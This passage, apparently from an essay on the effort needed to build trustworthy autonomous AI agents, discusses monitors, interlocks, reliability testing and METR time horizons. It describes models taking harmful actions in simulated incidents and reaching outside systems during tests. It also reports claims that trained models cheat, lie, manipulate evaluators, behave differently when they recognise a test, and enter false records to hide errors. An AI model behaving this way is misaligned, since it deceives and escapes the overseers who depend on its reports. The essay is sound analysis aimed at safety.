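Finding the incidents took considerable work that a count of Claude Code's lines would not include. The first search covered about 141,000 records of test runs and missed a group that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records for signs of internet access and used a model to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found no other cases as severe.

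Since the incidents, Anthropic has added tests for the faults it found. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The improvement is encouraging, but it is hard to test in a simulation whether a model would behave well in reality.

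### OpenAI's monitors and security requirements

OpenAI met a similar problem with models that work for long periods without supervision. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that staff using such a model had seen failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that examines each session as a whole, which can reveal a problem even when each action seems harmless on its own.

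The monitor works partly like an interlock. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small number of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The user still has to recognize a real alarm, so frequent false alarms would make the monitor less useful.

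According to Axios, OpenAI also disclosed in July that several of its models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. In August, OpenAI required its strictest security for all work involving cybersecurity or its Astra models, which it thought might have a critical level of hacking ability. It kept many computing jobs paused until it could move them to environments that met the new standard, starting with work on safety and alignment. It also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had focused on the training and internal use of its most advanced models.

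A monitor that can pause a session serves the same purpose as the emergency stop on a factory machine, because it does not depend on the model to stop itself. How much harm it prevents depends on the total delay between the start of a problem and the halt. If a monitor takes two minutes to detect a problem, a person takes another three to order a halt, and the system takes up to 30 seconds to stop the model's output, the model could keep working for five and a half minutes. An agent that acts every five seconds would take 66 actions in that time, only six of them after the order.

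A program that the model launched earlier could keep running after the model's output stops, unless another part of the system ends it. A sudden stop can also leave work half done, such as a database with only some of its records converted. Interrupting a spacecraft sequence poses the same difficulty. Halting a training job is probably the safe choice nearly every time, but an agent that runs a company's payments would need a more carefully designed safe state.

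OpenAI's security requirements act as an interlock on development, because a paused job cannot resume until its environment meets them. The company also restored limited access to the long-running model only after adding new tests and monitoring. The protection these conditions give depends on the tests behind them, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had models pass through testing with serious faults that the companies discovered only later.

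The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI is not passing this cost on to customers. If the 20% comes on top of the computing that the models already use, monitoring takes a sixth of the total. That share covers only machine time, not the work of the engineers who write the monitors, investigate the alarms and rebuild the test environments.

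## Estimating the effort for trustworthy autonomous AI

A company that wants an AI agent to pay its bills unattended has to decide how many people to assign to the project and for how long. It could estimate this from a reported figure for the control law's share of the work, a software cost model, the records of similar projects, or the amount of evidence it needs before it can trust the agent. The control-law figure is the easiest to apply but gives the least reliable estimate.

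### Scaling up from the control-law share

Dividing the effort spent on the control law by its share of the project gives the total:

```
total effort = control-law effort / control-law share
```

If the control law takes 10 person-months and makes up 20% of the work, the total is 50 person-months, or 5 times the core effort. If it makes up 5%, the total is 200 person-months, or 20 times the core effort. The 10% estimate for machining lines implies a total of 10 times the core effort, and the 1.6% estimate for Claude Code implies more than 60 times. Errors in the estimated share matter more when the share is small. Lowering it from 20% to 19% raises the total by about 5%, but lowering it from 5% to 4% raises the total by 25%.

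The share and the effort must also use the same unit. In the warehouse cart example, the narrow control law took 80 hours and made up 5% of the lines of code. Dividing 80 hours by 5% gives an estimate of 1,600 hours for the whole project, but the cart took 1,000.

A planner will also underestimate the total effort if they use the share from a team that skipped fault handling and tests, as some of the robot projects seem to have done.

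The formula can fail completely for an agent built on a rented model. The builders spend no time training the model, and zero divided by any share is zero, so the formula gives an estimate of zero for the permissions, tools and tests. Counting all of the training time would be just as misleading, as with Claude Code.

### Cost models and past projects

COCOMO II, a cost model that Barry Boehm and colleagues published in 2000, starts from the size of the whole program. It then applies multipliers for conditions that make the work harder or easier:

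```
person-months = 2.94 * (thousands of lines)^E * multipliers
```

For an average project, E is about 1.1, so doubling the size of a program slightly more than doubles the effort. A program of 50,000 lines with every multiplier at 1 takes about 217 person-months. The multiplier for required reliability runs from 0.82, when a failure would be a slight inconvenience, to 1.26, when it could endanger human life. At the highest rating, the same program takes about 274 person-months.

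The extra 26% can't be compared directly with a factor of 5 or 20 because the two methods start from different baselines. COCOMO II starts from all the code and an ordinary amount of testing, while the share method starts from the control law alone. To use COCOMO II, the planner therefore has to know already how much supporting code the project needs, which is much of what the estimate was supposed to provide.

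The reliability multiplier is also too coarse for autonomous machines. A device that may fail dangerously once in 1,000 hours and one that may fail dangerously once in a billion hours both get the top rating, although the second needs far more evidence. Because the model predates language models, it has no multiplier for an agent whose behavior depends on training.

Records of similar projects include work that planners tend to forget, such as late changes and repeated tests. If those projects took between 1.2 and 3 times their planned effort, a manager can budget within that range without knowing the cause of each overrun. The NASA teams that underestimated fault protection could have used such records if anyone had collected the hours from all the groups that worked on it.

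Few such records exist for agents, though some describe the work of checking them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. That is 44 researcher-weeks on one question, not counting Anthropic staff time.

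OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. The company hired people and moved existing researchers into this work, and growth picked up after its models reached Hugging Face's systems in July. This resembles the late staffing increases on NASA missions. But safety's share of all research cannot be calculated from a growth rate without the starting amount, and the work includes studies that serve many products.

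### Counting the evidence

The last method starts from the claim that the company wants to make. Suppose the agent must make a serious mistake in fewer than 1 in 10,000 payments. As with the learned controllers, the chance of n independent successes in a row is (1 - p)^n, where p is the true rate of mistakes. Testers need a run long enough that an agent with an unacceptable rate would complete it at most 5% of the time:

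```
(1 - p)^n <= 0.05
n >= ln(0.05) / ln(1 - p)
n is about 3 / p
```

The last step works because ln(0.05) is about -3 and, for a small p, ln(1 - p) is about -p. When p is 1 in 10,000, the exact answer is 29,956 payments, and the rule gives 30,000.

That number assumes no mistakes. With one mistake, the testers need about 47,000 payments to support the same claim, and with two they need about 63,000. If engineers fix the fault that caused a mistake, they have changed the agent, so strictly the count should start again.

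A good agent can fail this test through bad luck. An agent that makes mistakes at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 payments without a mistake. To have a 95% chance of passing, its error rate would need to be almost 60 times lower than the permitted rate.

Checking 30,000 payments at five minutes each would take a person 2,500 hours, more than a year of work. A program could compare each payment with a known correct answer, but somebody would first have to prepare 30,000 realistic cases. A company that switches to a new model every three months might have to repeat much of this work each time.

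#### Test miles and flight hours

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock of the research organization RAND applied this method to self-driving cars. Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A test fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. More demanding claims need many more miles:

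| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rate is no higher than for human drivers, after a test with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimated rate is within 20% of the true rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

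The mileage in the last row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. If the cars were only 5% safer than people, showing it would take 215 billion miles.

Waymo's 127 million driverless miles fall short of the 275 million needed, so they could not support the claim about deaths even if no one had died. They provide much better evidence about crashes and injuries, which are more common. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers also need other evidence, such as simulations and tests of particular situations, and that some uncertainty will remain when the cars go on sale.

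Aircraft software can have far stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA consider a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

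Fixing bugs during the test does not shorten the test enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyze, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after testers removed the first bug to under 0.1% after they removed the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight target once testers removed the 23rd bug, but finding that bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

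Adding separately written versions doesn't avoid the problem either, because engineers would have to show that the versions rarely fail together. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. That joint rate is far higher than it would be if the versions failed independently, but a century of testing would probably not reveal it. Testers could then wrongly conclude that the failures were independent and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

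The exception is a system that seldom has to act and that engineers can test quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing to the same target would take 16 days if a program received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second. An agent that made one important decision a month could still take too long to test, because each decision could take minutes or hours and someone would have to judge millions of answers.

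Despite these limits, measurement can still be useful for less demanding claims. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the reliability levels that engineers can justify scientifically as relatively modest. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) shows that quantifying reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably impractical in many others. For an office agent, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 might be both useful and practical to check.

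#### What testers can add to the count

Engineers usually know something about a machine before they test it. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, objects that Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out the precautions developers take before testing. The contributor's research group instead asks how much safe driving adds to the confidence developers already had.

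Suppose the payment agent's engineers are 90% sure that serious mistakes are rarer than one in a million, and give a 10% chance to a hidden flaw that makes one payment in 1,000 go wrong. After 3,000 correct payments, the chance that the flaw exists falls to about 0.6%, so a fairly short test has added a lot of confidence. If the possible flaw affects one payment in 10,000, the same test lowers its probability only to about 8%. These results depend heavily on which flaws the engineers thought of, and the same contributor warns that strong claims remain hard to prove.

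The 3/p rule also requires independent trials that resemble real use, which are hard to arrange for an agent. Thirty thousand invoices from three suppliers may be only a few distinct tests. An attacker who hides instructions in an invoice can search for wording that works, so an agent that fails once in a million ordinary payments might fail on nearly every attack.

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, said in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that AI systems can become aware of a test and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. More trials would then measure the model's behavior during tests more precisely without showing how it behaves afterward.

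### Time horizons at different success rates

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete with 50% probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon is not how long the model can work alone.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the 50% horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These tasks mostly involve software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months.

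Raising the required success rate shortens the horizon considerably. In May 2026, the critic Gary Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the 16-hour horizon then making news applied only to 50% success. At 80%, the horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was four hours, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Real work gives much shorter horizons:

| Tasks | Success rate | Length of task |
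|---|---:|---:|
| METR, best public models, November 2026 | 50% | Up to 27 hours |
| METR, Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | 50% | About 16 hours |
| METR, Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | 80% | 4 hours |
| Research work at OpenAI | 80% | 16 minutes |
| Research work at Google | 80% | 9 minutes |

The last two rows come from Naam, who raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. METR's tasks are self-contained, with instructions a newcomer can follow, whereas real research depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of a company's code. The people METR timed on its tasks were also new to the material. A specialist might finish much faster, so the same task could count as shorter on a company's scale than on METR's.

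METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. The two figures for Mythos Preview allow a rough extrapolation. The model's odds of success were 1 to 1 at 16 hours and 4 to 1 at four hours, so each halving of the task length doubled the odds. If that pattern continued, the model would reach 99% on tasks of about 10 minutes and 99.99% on tasks of about six seconds.

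METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would take about two years to grow from 10 minutes to 16 hours, and the 99.99% horizon would take about four years to grow from six seconds to 16 hours. Both estimates depend on the shape of a curve far from the data, and Marcus doubts that the trend must continue.

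The starting lengths are uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human task times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A low success rate matters less when someone can easily check the answers, because the agent can try again. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Retrying could therefore raise its success rate to about two thirds, but only if a reliable check identified the good attempts. Had the attempts been independent, each with a 50% chance of success, seven tries would have produced at least one success in 99% of cases.

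For the same reason, repeated runs provide less evidence than their number suggests. METR runs a model about 1,000 times, with six attempts per task, which implies roughly 170 tasks. If every run were independent, a perfect score would rule out failure rates above 0.3%. If only the tasks were independent, the limit would be about 1.8%, which is much too high for an AI that pays bills.

### When writing code becomes cheap

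Suppose a team spends 10 units of effort on the control law, 40 on supporting code and 50 on verification. If AI cuts the effort for the control law and supporting code by 90% but leaves verification unchanged, the total falls from 100 units to 55, and verification's share rises from 50% to 91%.

| Illustrative project | Control law | Supporting code | Verification | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
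| Original | 10 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
| Coding ten times cheaper | 1 | 4 | 50 | 55 |
| Coding ten times cheaper, verification halved | 1 | 4 | 25 | 30 |
| Coding and verification both ten times cheaper | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Coding ten times cheaper, twice as much code to write and verify | 2 | 8 | 100 | 110 |

Eliminating all coding effort would only halve the total, to 50. The last row shows that the total can even rise if the team writes more code because coding takes less effort. In the second row, the control law's share falls from 10% to under 2%. A planner who assumed that the control law's 1 unit of effort was still 10% of the work would predict a total of 10, less than a fifth of the 55 that the project needs.

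The example treats the control law and supporting code as pure programming. In a real project, developing them also requires design decisions and measurements of the plant, and AI might not reduce the effort for those tenfold.

GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent suggests how much cheaper large programs have become to write. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the company produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust code in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work. The AI bill was about $120,000, or at most 15 cents a line. The engineer estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two, which would mean the rewrite took about 15–30% of the time.

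The rewritten software is a harness, so this is direct evidence about the effort that supporting engineering for an agent takes. The case is favorable because the existing program already defines much of what the new one should do, and engineers can run both on the same input and compare the results, whereas a team building its first payment agent has no older version to copy. The figures also do not separate writing from testing, and the time saved depends on the engineer's guess at how long the project would have taken the old way, which nobody tried.

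### How far AI can cut verification

AI can help most when a program can check whether an answer is right. An agent can write thousands of tests for a rule that caps payments at $500, run them overnight, and correct the code when one fails. If a requirement is stated precisely, the agent can sometimes write a mathematical proof that a separate proof checker confirms, so nobody has to trust the agent.

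Validation is harder to automate because somebody has to decide whether the $500 cap is the right requirement. An agent could point out that the specification for Uber's test car ignored jaywalkers, but people would still have to decide how the car should treat them and gather evidence that the revised version works.

Agents at OpenAI also did better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. Their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) adds that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that need substantial correction. Any estimate of the labor saved should include the time spent finding those mistakes.

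Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of OpenAI's successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. If the success rate is 35% and half of the successes need help, agents finish about 18% of these tasks alone. This estimate is rough because the success rate is from October and the intervention data is from earlier in the year.

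AI is weaker at designing the tests. METR asked models to create new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This suggests that AI will reduce the effort of running tests sooner than the effort of deciding what to test, though it may get better at both.

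Much of the work in METR's evaluations lies outside the automatic test. The roughly 1,000 runs for a new model take about a day in theory, but the whole process takes at least one or two weeks because the equipment breaks, tasks need repair and people have to check whether the model cheated. Making each run ten times faster would save less than a day.

Some evidence takes time to collect, however capable the software is. A fleet has to drive real miles, and a payment agent has to go through a year-end closing before anyone knows how it handles one. Simulation can replace some of this waiting if the simulator is realistic enough to support the claim being made.

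Using one model to check another could save more labor, if the two make different mistakes. Models trained on similar data may misread the same invoice in the same way, and testing whether they fail together runs into Butler and Finelli's problem. With ABB's Spec2Control, a more modest precedent, human review made up about nine tenths of the labor on a generated diagram. If the same were true of agents, the human attention they require would be a better basis for estimates than the effort of writing code.

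### Whether industrial shares apply to AI

The case for using industrial experience is strongest for the harness. A payment agent has to read invoices correctly, stay within spending limits, avoid paying twice after a lost connection, and stop when a person tells it to. A smarter model would still need these functions. Engineers of machining lines, spacecraft and cars all found such work extensive, and they had little reason to copy one another's accounts. A planner who budgets only for the model and a successful demonstration will therefore probably budget too little.

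The 2026 test incidents support this view, because proper network isolation would have prevented the ones at Anthropic even with the same models. A company can also build isolation, permissions and monitors without waiting for a theory of how language models behave. This argument justifies planning for a lot of supporting engineering, but it doesn't justify multiplying the core effort by 5 or by 20.

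However, a trained model's aims are neither specified nor verified. An operator types in a PID controller's setpoint, and anyone can read it. A language model's developers reward certain answers during training, then infer from its behavior what it has learned to pursue. If it has learned the wrong thing, no line of code contains the error, and engineers could build an excellent harness around a model that is looking for ways to bypass it, a problem that designers of a drill's interlock don't have.

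The most worrying form of this argument comes from Christiano's lectures. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) summarizes his claim that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalize cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. For example, a payment agent rewarded whenever its accounts balance could learn to enter a false transaction that makes them balance. Penalizing the false entries that reviewers catch could then teach it to make false entries they miss.

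BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano thinks there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) describes Geoffrey Hinton's message at the same lectures as equally chilling. These are expert judgments about unprecedented events, so they aren't based on an observed failure rate. Mother Jones notes that many premises of such arguments remain hotly contested. The narrower claim about training rewards doesn't depend on the three-year forecast, and developers can test it on existing models.

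METR provided separate evidence that verification of the core is weak. In October 2026, it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

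If the risk was low because the model had limited ability, Anthropic's spending on safeguards up to July does not show how much those safeguards improved safety. A more capable model could need far more work to be equally safe, and nobody can calculate how much from the earlier budget. The review also concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested, so extra work on the harness would be worthwhile too.

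If making a model's aims dependable is the hard part, training, which counts as control-law work, might take more than half the effort. Multiplying the core effort by 20 would then greatly overestimate the total. The usual estimation methods cannot give a better number because they apply to work that engineers know how to do. Nobody knows how many person-years it will take to discover a training method that reliably produces the intended aims.

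Old shares may also be unreliable because AI may soon do most of the labor they measured. Mother Jones reports METR's November finding that AI development at Anthropic, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was already roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. If agents' time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about a hundredfold during a two-year project. A plan based on what agents could do at the start would be obsolete long before the end, and a share of engineer hours from a 2001 machining line would have little relevance to the project.

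The evidence for such rapid change has gaps. Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's report, so outsiders cannot check the doubling. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models real tasks from its own work, and that none met its standard for an employee. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

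Faster AI labor would also increase the amount to verify. Suppose a company releases four models a year and 50 people spend three months checking each one. If AI doubles the pace to eight models and each check takes the same amount of work, the company needs 100 people, or its 50 people can spend only half as long on each model. AI reviewers could do the extra checking, and BetaKit reports that Christiano expects people to need them because much of AI development will soon be extremely hard for humans to follow. The company would then also have to verify the reviewers, including whether they can detect a model that is hiding what it does.
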